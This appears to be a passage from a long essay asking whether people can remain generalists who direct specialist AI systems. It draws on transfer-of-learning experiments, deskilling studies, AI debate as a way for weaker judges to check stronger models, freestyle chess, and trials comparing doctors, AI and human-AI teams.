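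Another commenter, Will Conner, suggests that a generally intelligent system has to carry knowledge across domains, form new goals when the situation changes and pursue them flexibly. Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be wise even though it spoke only when asked. The comparison gives some support to the view that people would remain the generalists, because someone has to know what to ask an oracle. But developers are turning models into agents, and in ARC-AGI-3 Astra has to work out the goal of a game for itself, although someone else designed the game.

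Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They say the term used to imply reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions, and that benchmarks give little evidence of this because developers train models to do well on them. They also say that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to define the work and correct it. The objection to benchmarks is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation does not release the games it uses for official scores. What OpenAI reports about its own agents is consistent with the claim that models depend on people.

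Much of the disagreement over whether today's AI systems count as artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about how to define it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition from psychology requires a system to match an educated adult in every ability, and that the systems from 2025 fail because their abilities are uneven. Chen and colleagues require broad competence but allow gaps, so the same systems pass. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since suggested that people may look back on Astra as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize says it makes no such claim about the model.

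We don't need to decide whether to call a machine generally intelligent, because the label doesn't determine how well it does a generalist's work. A machine could be generally intelligent in Chen's sense and still be worse than people at that work. Another could fail the psychologists' test because it forgets what happened yesterday, yet do better than the planner on every task that can be finished within a day.

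### Where people still have a measurable lead

Long-term memory is the clearest candidate, because anyone can retest it. The tester gives a system a piece of information, assigns it other work for a week and then checks whether it uses the information without a reminder. The result will depend on whether the system may keep notes. *Definitional alignment* notes that the psychological definition doesn't state whether performance with careful prompting is enough, and it is similarly unclear whether memory from a database should count. How the system remembers would probably not matter to a city using it, so for the human-generalist view the test should allow whatever tools the system would have at work.

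People's only remaining advantage over AI systems in learning an unfamiliar task is lower cost, at least in closed games with quick feedback. Harder tests may show a wider gap again. ARC Prize is looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation, where nobody sets the goal in advance.

Researchers can measure people's lead over AI in choosing and judging problems by counting how often experts reject a machine's unaided work and how often people have to step in. Both counts would be more convincing if outsiders collected them from many more than two papers and in fields other than AI. The same experts would also need to judge human work, without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced each piece, because reviewers reject much human work too.

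Nobody has yet shown by measurement whether people are better than AI systems at combining knowledge from different fields. One test would be to give the same documents to an AI system working alone and to planners using one, then ask hydrologists, lawyers and residents to compare the resulting flood plans without knowing who made them. This would show which plan the reviewers preferred, but not whether its flood wall was high enough.

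## Can people remain generalists if they leave specialised knowledge to machines?

The planner learned her job before machines could do much of it. She had to read hydrology reports, sit through planning appeals and work out borrowing schedules by hand, and she may owe some of her skill at combining fields to that work. A successor who left all of it to machines would be relying on the third premise of the human-generalist view, that people can remain generalists without specialised knowledge of their own. Whether the successor could remain a generalist depends partly on where general skill comes from.

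### Noticing that two problems are alike

Psychologists study transfer by showing people the solution to one problem and then giving them another that looks different but can be solved the same way. The best-known experiments use a problem about a stomach tumour that a doctor can't operate on. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would affect neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions, so that they reach full strength only where they meet.

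In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked 143 students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and the mines go off only under a large force, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. Other students read about a general who sends small groups down those roads to put on a parade. His solution is the same, but his problem is much less like the doctor's. The researchers told students who read a story that it might contain a hint. Of those who read about the fortress, 76% thought of the converging rays, compared with 49% of those who read about the parade and 8% of those who read no story.

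Students did far worse when nobody told them to use the story. In a later experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, including the one about the fortress, for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried the tumour problem. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 solved it. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 did, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that just one of those three had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story about equally well. When students memorised only the fortress story, 43% solved the problem before receiving a hint and 76% had solved it by the end. Pedone (2001) summarises this line of research with similar figures, reporting that about 10% of people find the solution with no story, 30% with a story, and roughly another 50% after a hint.

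The groups were small, and the students had no professional interest in tumours or fortresses. But those who failed had written down the necessary knowledge from memory a few minutes earlier, and did not realise that it was relevant.

The planner's AI system could supply that realisation by telling her that her problem resembled one in another field. She could then probably work out the rest, as most of the students did, but the machine would have done the part that people find hardest. To notice the resemblance herself, she would need to know something about both fields.

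Resemblances can also mislead. In another experiment, students first suggested their own ways to capture the fortress. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. This wouldn't work, since the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The researchers had asked students for every idea, even ones they rejected, so some may have seen the flaw. Seeing it requires some understanding of the tumour problem, not just an eye for similarities.

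### What experts see

Specialised knowledge changes which problems look similar to a person. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Everyone had to group the problems by how they would be solved, without solving them. The doctoral students and the undergraduates made almost the same number of groups, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, but put different problems together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two about blocks on a slope. Six of the doctoral students paired two problems that looked nothing alike but could both be solved using conservation of energy.

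Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 problems that combined the same objects with different physical laws. Two of the problems differed only in the question at the end. A student who had taken only one mechanics course sorted the problems entirely by their surface features. A physics professor sorted all but one by the law the researchers had in mind. A fourth-year physics student grouped the problems by law but subdivided the groups by the objects involved.

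The main comparison involved only 16 people, and later work suggests the divide is less sharp. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each. They report in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* that their findings contrast with those of Chi and colleagues. The beginners varied widely in expertise, and some grouped the problems about as well as graduate students did. A person may therefore need only an introductory course to begin seeing the principles in a field.

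These experiments suggest that much of what looks like a general talent for making connections is specialised knowledge organised around principles. A city planner who has learned how a reservoir absorbs a surge of water may see that a reserve fund can absorb a surge in costs. If she knows only that a reservoir is a lake behind a dam, she has no such principle to apply to the city's budget.

### Training general ability directly

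People could avoid depending on specialised knowledge if they could train general ability directly. Researchers have tried this with memory exercises, video games, chess and music lessons. They distinguish near transfer (improvement on tasks similar to the training) from far transfer (improvement on tasks that have little in common with it).

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies, covering 21,968 participants. Practising memory tasks improved performance on other memory tasks. Across all the programmes, the average effect on dissimilar tasks, known as far transfer, was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. This effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for the tendency to publish positive results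 and counted only studies whose control group had also done something demanding. They call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition".

More recent evidence is mixed. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* combines five trials with 397 participants who had mild cognitive impairment, and finds a lasting far-transfer effect of 0.02. With so few people, the true effect could be modestly positive or negative. In *Near and far transfer* (2022), Bigand and Tillmann dispute a separate meta-analysis that found no effect of music training. They say it left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the active control groups. Their reanalysis of the data found a significant effect.

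Even arithmetic may not transfer from one setting to another. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all did complex calculations effectively at work, but they did much worse on arithmetic as schools teach it. Schoolchildren did better on simple abstract problems, but only 1% could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children solved.

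A broader kind of teaching has had more success. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, analyse a randomised trial with 2,870 pupils in 30 American schools. A reading programme that used science and social studies lessons also raised mathematics scores, and the gain was still there 14 months after the programme ended. Gilbert and Kim attribute about half of the gain to better reading. The benefit came through broad reading skill rather than knowledge of the lesson topics, so general skill can't be only a collection of specialised facts. However, the mathematics tests were mostly word problems, so they also tested reading.

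None of these studies took specialised knowledge away from adults to see how much general ability was left. Sala and colleagues suggest that people who excel in several fields do so because they have high cognitive ability and learn faster. The planner's successor might have just as much of that ability if machines held all the specialised knowledge, but it would make her a generalist only if she used it to learn.

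### Relying on experts

Nobody can learn everything, so any generalist must take some things on trust. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that this can be rational. Suppose a hydrologist has good evidence that a river will rise by two metres, and a planner has good reason to believe that the hydrologist has this evidence. In Hardwig's view, the planner then has good reason to believe the forecast, even without having the evidence herself. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) recounts Hardwig's remark that he believes many things for which he has no evidence. Hardwig could imagine gathering evidence for some of them, but he lacks the time and ability to do so for all.

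Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If knowing something required having all the evidence oneself, none of them would know what their own paper established.

Hardwig accepts that this kind of trust is blind, because someone who could fully assess an expert's reasons would hardly need the expert. Other philosophers have tried to explain how blind trust could still be justified. In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) proposes a way it can give a person knowledge.

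The expert in this argument could be a machine. If a flood model has accurately predicted the last 50 high tides, the planner has some reason to trust its next prediction. But she may trust a hydrologist partly because he has colleagues who would challenge his mistakes and a reputation to lose. She can also infer more about what else he knows from his past successes than she could from a machine's, because the abilities of today's AI systems are so uneven.

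Trust also works better for single claims than for combinations of them. Suppose the hydrologist says that a wall will hold against anything up to a once-in-a-century flood, and a financier recommends a 30-year loan to pay for it. Both may be right. But if the planner thinks "once in a century" means that the city is safe for a hundred years, she will underestimate the risk of a flood before the loan is repaid. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years (1 − 0.99^30). She doesn't need to know how to calculate the flood's height, but she needs to understand the hydrologist's phrase to combine the two pieces of advice. A machine could explain it to her if she realised that she had misunderstood.

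### Speaking a field's language

The sociologist Harry Collins uses the term "interactional expertise" for a level of understanding between mastering a field and trusting its experts blindly. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* explains it as fluency in a field's language without the ability to take part fully in its work. Collins had spent more than 30 years studying physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports that he answered seven questions about the subject and that a panel of physicists took him for an experienced researcher in the field.

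Collins (2016) describes a more elaborate test in which he, gravitational-wave physicists, other physicists and social scientists answered eight technical questions. He calls some of the participants "savvy". The table shows the marks.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by "savvy" social scientists | Marked by other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
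| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| "Savvy" physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| "Savvy" social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The gravitational-wave physicists rated Collins only slightly below their colleagues and well above the other physicists. So someone who has never practised a field can discuss it almost as well as the people who practise it.

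The marks from the other social scientists are just as relevant to the planner. They gave everyone between 17 and 20, so they could hardly tell the experts' answers from the rest. Only two people did this marking, and the rest of the test was small too. But if the result holds more widely, a person who knows nothing about a field can't judge a machine's answer just by reading it carefully.

Interactional expertise also takes time to acquire. Collins had been immersed in the field since 1972. A planner who tried to become as fluent in hydrology, finance, law and politics would face the same burden of knowledge that makes human experts specialise. She may need much less fluency than he had, because she only has to ask good questions and notice bad answers, but his test doesn't show how much less.

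### Judging machines that argue

A non-expert could listen to two AI systems argue about the answer instead of learning the field. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story. The judges couldn't see the story, but a program confirmed which of the models' quotations from it were genuine. People who judged these debates got 88% of the answers right, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

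These judges could easily have understood the text they lacked, whereas the planner might not understand the evidence on hydrology even if she saw it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of questions, with weaker language models as judges instead of people. Debate helped when the judge was missing a text. The results were mixed in subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability.

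In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19. People who heard two AI advisers take opposite sides were about 10% more accurate than people who heard only one. Prior beliefs seem to have affected the improvement, which was about 15% for people who already held mainstream views and about 5% for sceptics.

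A debate would probably help the planner most when a quotation could settle the matter, for example if two systems disagreed about what a planning law allows. If they disagreed about whether a flood model treats silt correctly, she might have to go by which sounded more convincing. Nobody in these experiments had to combine the results of several debates into one plan.

### What happens to skill when AI does the work

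Even specialists may lose some of their knowledge if they stop using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the system. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648.

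That is a fall of about a fifth, and a missed adenoma can have serious consequences. But the study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload might have changed at the same time. It also measured a skill that depends largely on attention and perception, so a doctor who had become worse at spotting growths might know as much medicine as before.

Students may never acquire the knowledge in the first place. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues report an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In mathematics practice sessions, some students used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave teacher-designed hints without giving away answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version raised them by 127%.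 In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

So the harm depended on the tool's design. But even the tutoring version, which more than doubled practice scores, did not clearly improve what students could do alone. The experiment covered a few sessions with a 2023 model that often got the problems wrong, so it can't show what years of schooling with a better tutor would do.

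Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks using a programming library they didn't know, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a quiz afterwards, they scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person would need to check a machine's work.

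How people used the assistant mattered here too. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or asked follow-up questions about the code it wrote, tended to do better in the quiz than those who just took the code. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn anyway. The quiz came straight after the tasks and covered one library, so it doesn't show whether those who just took the code would have caught up after a few weeks on the job.

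Larger studies of everyday use can't measure learning so directly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, looking for a pattern in their practice that may reflect reliance on AI. For most users, skill tended to grow more slowly when the pattern was stronger, but this was not the case for those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. Among newer users who reached one of those competitions, those whose practice shifted further towards the pattern tended to perform better without AI. A possible explanation is that some people use AI to practise more effectively while others use it to avoid practice.

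*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap in the evidence. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. Records of AI use at work cover huge numbers of people, but they show how people apply skills they already have. The paper doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning at scale, but it warns that current methods could easily miss such an effect. This matters for the human-generalist view because the loss might not show until the next generation of workers. The planner could work well with machines for the rest of her career using what she learned before they arrived, and the city could learn little from her success about how her successor would manage.

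### Generalists who rely on others today

The premise looks stronger because some people already work across fields they haven't mastered. A judge may hear a medical case and an engineering case on the same day. Editors publish articles on subjects they never studied, and a hospital manager need not know how to perform surgery. Willard (1990) argues in *Authority* that public decision-makers can't avoid depending on experts, and that asking every decision-maker to master every complex field is no solution. He also warns that deferring to authority tends to close off debate.

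These people also rely on specialised knowledge, though, whether their own or someone else's. The judge knows the law thoroughly and can watch each side's lawyers question the other side's experts. An editor can send an article to reviewers, and the hospital manager employs surgeons who would refuse a dangerous instruction. The generalists need less specialised knowledge mainly because other people have it. If the surgeons, reviewers and expert witnesses also left their knowledge to machines, the generalists would lose the people who now protect them from mistakes.

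A more radical defence is that knowledge held in a machine could still belong to the person who uses it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto knew where the museum was before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because the notebook plays the same part in his life as memory in hers.

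Clark and Chalmers don't think every source a person might consult counts as part of her knowledge. Otto always has his notebook with him, can easily find things in it and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are unsure whether that is essential. A reliable AI system on the planner's phone could meet the other conditions, but she has never considered most of the information it can give her. If she must already have accepted information for it to count as her knowledge, very little of what the system holds is hers.

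Even if all of this knowledge counts as the planner's, the tumour experiments suggest that she would still need a reason to ask the machine about a field before she could use it. Similarly, Otto opens his notebook because he already wants to visit the museum. The address might come to Inga's mind while she is thinking about something else, but it is unlikely to come to Otto's. An AI system that supplied relevant facts at the right moment without being asked would solve this problem, but it would be doing more of the integration itself.

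### How much knowledge a generalist needs

Nobody has measured how much a generalist needs to know about each field. Collins could judge gravitational-wave physics without practising it, and some of Mason and Singh's beginners could recognise principles after little training, so a generalist doesn't need an expert's command of every field. But the social scientists gave every set of answers similar marks, which suggests that she needs some knowledge of each one. For the flood plan, she would need to know roughly what a flood model takes into account, what its probabilities mean and what usually makes such models fail, but she could leave the equations to the machine.

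Knowing at least one field in depth would probably also help her. She would have seen how a convincing answer can turn out to be wrong, and might be more careful with answers in other fields. This is a plausible guess based on how people like judges and editors work, but the far-transfer results are a reason to doubt that this caution carries over easily.

In *What kinds of learning will be valuable*, the researcher Andy Matuschak separates the knowledge people need because today's machines make mistakes from the knowledge they would need even if machines improved. When he had GPT-4 translate code from one programming language to another, he needed to know both languages to check its work. A better model could remove that need, because the task has a right answer and the model already had all the information. In urban planning, by contrast, people often work out what they want only by doing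 the task. To guide a machine through it, they need the vocabulary to describe what they want and the taste to recognise it. Matuschak doubts that people could develop judgement if they knew nothing, or that a small reserve of knowledge, such as the Great Books, would be enough to maintain it.

The findings on transfer are about human minds, so they should still hold when the tools improve. The findings on lost skill depend more on the tools tested. A patient AI tutor available at any hour could teach people more than they would have learned without it. But Shen and Tamkin tested an assistant that answered questions. They expect agents that do whole tasks to have a larger effect on learning, because the person does even less of the work.

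Better machines would also make fewer mistakes, and those that remained would probably be harder to notice. The planner might then need more specialised knowledge to catch them, but have less reason to acquire it. If the machines became so reliable that nobody needed to check them, her successor could know almost nothing about hydrology without making the flood plan worse. But the plan would then depend on a human generalist only for decisions about what the residents want.

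## Does a human generalist improve on a machine working alone?

Even if the planner keeps enough knowledge of each field to question a machine's answers, her questions may not improve the flood plan. If the machine is strong, she has few mistakes to correct and many right answers that she might change for the worse.

### The condition for a gain

Suppose a machine answers a long list of questions, each correctly with probability p, and the planner can change any of its answers. If she overturns its right answers at rate a and corrects its wrong ones at rate b, the share of final answers that are right is p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b. The machine alone would get a share p of them right, so she improves on it only if (1 − p)b is greater than pa, or equivalently if b/a is greater than p/(1 − p).

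| Machine's accuracy (p) | b must exceed | Mistakes she must correct if she overturns 1% of right answers | Mistakes she must correct if she overturns 5% of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4a | more than 4% | more than 20% |
| 90% | 9a | more than 9% | more than 45% |
| 95% | 19a | more than 19% | more than 95% |
| 99% | 99a | more than 99% | impossible |

A planner who overturns one right answer in 20 can therefore help a machine that is right 90% of the time, as long as she corrects nearly half of its mistakes. With a machine that is right 99% of the time, she would do harm even if she corrected every mistake, because in 100 answers she would fix one and spoil about five.

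A human generalist can improve a machine's work without being better than the machine. Even if she would get most of the answers wrong alone, she can help by changing only the machine's answers that she has good reason to doubt.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a similar condition and apply it to seven medical studies. In each study, doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. With knee scans, the doctors overrode the system's right answers 249 times and corrected its wrong ones 203 times, so their final accuracy was 77%, against 80% for the system alone. With spinal X-rays, they overrode 25 right answers and corrected 55 wrong ones, so their final accuracy was 88%, against 78% for the system alone. In three of the seven studies, doctors who saw the system's answer were more accurate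 than either the doctors or the system alone. The doctors alone were slightly more accurate than the system in those three studies, and less accurate in the other four.

By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, doctors in the four failures lost more by trusting themselves than by trusting the machine. In the knee study, doctors kept a wrong diagnosis 238 times when the machine was right, but gave up a right diagnosis only 21 times when the machine was wrong. The other three failures show the same pattern. This suggests a different explanation from the paper's "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it.

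The planner could improve her chances of doing better than the machine alone by reviewing only the answers it marks as uncertain. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, of which ten are wrong, and marks 20 as uncertain, including eight of the wrong ones. The machine is right on only 60% of those 20, so she needs to correct mistakes at more than one and a half times the rate at which she overturns right answers. She would miss the other two mistakes, and the method works only if mistakes are more common among the marked answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time. When an adviser's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes, people were more likely to do better with its help than either could alone.

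The formula leaves out how much each mistake matters. A reviewer who catches one error that would have flooded a hospital may be worth having even if she introduces several trivial ones. The formula also treats a and b as constant, although b could fall if she lost skill through lack of practice. Most importantly, it applies only after someone has chosen the questions and decided what counts as a right answer, so a person who only sets goals and chooses problems could be indispensable without correcting anything.

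### Chess with and without people

For more than 20 years, chess players have worked with programs that can beat them. In freestyle chess, a player may use any help, including computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) describes the best-known result, in which two American amateurs used three computers to beat teams of strong grandmasters. The amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were rated 1685 and 1398, far below grandmaster level.

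Hardware doesn't explain their win either. Two much more powerful machines, running the Hydra program on 16 and 32 processors, had already been eliminated, as ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported. The amateurs' advantage was probably in how they used their computers and decided which analysis to believe. This is encouraging for the human-generalist view, since two people with little specialised knowledge got more out of machines than experts did.

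Machines soon needed less help, and in June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first in a qualifier with 112 entrants, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Teams of people and computers still finished ahead of it in the final. Nickel, in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, credits much of the winning team's success to the opening knowledge of Iweta Rajlich, an international master. Her husband Vasik, who led the team, had written the chess program Rybka. People could still help, but the winners were specialists in chess and chess programming.

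The human contribution has become harder to find in correspondence chess, where players can take days over a move and may use computers. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards (2023) reports in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he himself won the thirty-second with only two more wins than losses, and that one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

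In 2017, Edwards could still beat the Russian champion with a new move. Initial computer analysis showed Black winning a piece, but a deeper search confirmed that the move was good. Neural-network programs then became so strong that he thinks people's main remaining hope is to manoeuvre slowly in positions with locked pawns. He tried this in the world final, but his plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw. He chose another plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

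The thirty-fourth final began in December 2024. According to the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026), players had finished 54% of the games by August 2026, and all of those were draws. Entries for the preliminary round had nevertheless risen by about 23% in a year, so people still want to play.

The draws leave very little room for improvement, but they don't prove that the players add nothing, because two sides that play almost perfectly will usually draw whoever chooses the moves. Entering a computer on its own in the same final would be a more direct test. Even so, the history of freestyle chess shows that people can improve on a machine that would beat them, and that this advantage may not last long.

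### Experiments on many kinds of task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes people as able to reason about diverse problems and AI systems as doing specific tasks that people find difficult, which is close to the human-generalist view. The paper combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

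One set of experiments used the same set-up for several tasks, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time on two of them, identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone got 81% of the birds right, and 90% with the AI. They got 55% of the reviews right alone, and 69% with the AI. Compared with the AI alone, adding a person therefore raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on birds but lowered it by four on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The amateurs who won at freestyle chess were an exception, since they used computers well without being strong players.

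The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose among fixed options, but gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. There were only 34 results for creative tasks, so that gain could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, however. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may benefit because a person can supply the main idea while a machine fills in the routine parts.

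A more recent medical study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, compared explanations of end-of-life care written by doctors, by AI, and by AI with a doctor's revisions. Health professionals rated the revised drafts highest for medical validity, with an estimated 85% of scores at 4 or above, compared with 65% for the doctors' texts and 53% for the AI's unrevised drafts. The study covered only invented scenarios at a single centre. The AI alone was no better than the doctors, so the study doesn't show what would happen with a much stronger machine.

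Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeat the work for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35 standard deviations. This shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it isn't good evidence that combinations are getting worse.

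Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In most of the earlier experiments, the AI made a complete decision and a person then made the final choice, roughly as the planner would when reviewing a finished plan. Dividing the work might be better than having a person review the AI's decisions, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison can't establish what caused the difference.

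*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an exception to the average. A language model considered a conventional program's advice on how much stock to order, and people then made the final decision. They scored about 10% higher than people without the model or the model without people, whichever did better. Stock control is a little more like planning than spotting fake reviews is, because it requires weighing uncertain demand against late deliveries. But the experiment used only three sets of conditions.

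People may also need practice with a particular machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the papers behind the 2024 result. Humans and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the AI explained its answers and people later found out whether those answers were right. When the AI gave explanations but people got no such feedback, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. Feedback comes much later in some jobs than in others. A radiologist might learn within days whether a machine's diagnosis was right, while a planner who relies on a machine to design a flood wall may retire before a flood tests it.

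### Doctors with and without AI

Medicine has some of the best experiments on people using recent AI systems. One of the newest, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found that doctors with an AI assistant included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% for doctors without it. This shows that the AI helped the doctors, but we need its score when it works alone to know whether they improved on it.

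*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison using cases based on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists in ten fields, from cardiology to dermatology. In a randomised study, 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions, so the researchers could score each plan for omissions as well as errors.

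Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, but the plans still scored lower than those of the leading models working alone. Some doctors didn't use the AI, and those who did exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average. They often left out good suggestions it made.

Following the models' advice directly could have caused severe harm in 3% to 25% of cases, depending on the model, mostly because the advice omitted something important. Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the doctors' own plans would have produced plans that scored higher than either the doctors' originals or the advice they got from it. So the doctors knew things that were missing from that advice. However, a simple program could merge two lists of suggestions, and the comparison was with GPT-5.4 as the doctors used it, not with the best that a model could do alone.

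Earlier trials are consistent with this. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians and an AI system made separate diagnoses, and the system then wrote a synthesis comparing them. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the two combinations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed advice that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test these explanations.

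Better diagnoses do not always help patients. In *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* (Hindustan Times), the physician Rajiva Gupta cites a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. Someone still has to find a treatment that the patient can afford, tolerate and accept. A generalist might contribute more by doing this than by checking the diagnosis, but most trials don't measure that contribution.

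### Software in the coordinating role

The planner may also have to compete with a machine that reviews and combines other machines' work. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play five medical roles. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) explains that these simulated doctors debate each case and agree whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, October 2026) reported a peer-reviewed study in which, under controlled simulation conditions, the system was more accurate than generalist doctors and chose tests with lower estimated costs.

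The same model plays all five specialists in MAI-DxO, so the system doesn't combine independent experts. It is better evidence that software can organise a broad model's knowledge than that software can reconcile specialists who disagree.

Wu and colleagues tested teams with more independence, in which one model either revised another's plan or combined several separate plans. The teams didn't always beat the best model alone, and they needed a strong model as the final reviewer. Teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work, probably because different models make different mistakes. A person might be a valuable reviewer for the same reason, but her a and b would have to compare well with those of another machine, which may cost far less to consult.

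Software can also decide which cases a person sees. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes a skin cancer service at two hospital sites in which an AI system discharged patients with harmless conditions and sent high-risk cases to dermatologists. It managed 8,391 patients and saved clinicians an estimated 2,851 hours. False negatives were rare, and the researchers found no adverse outcomes in the follow-up available. The machine sorted the cases and people supplied the specialised judgement, which is nearly the reverse of the view that people would be the generalists and AI the specialist.

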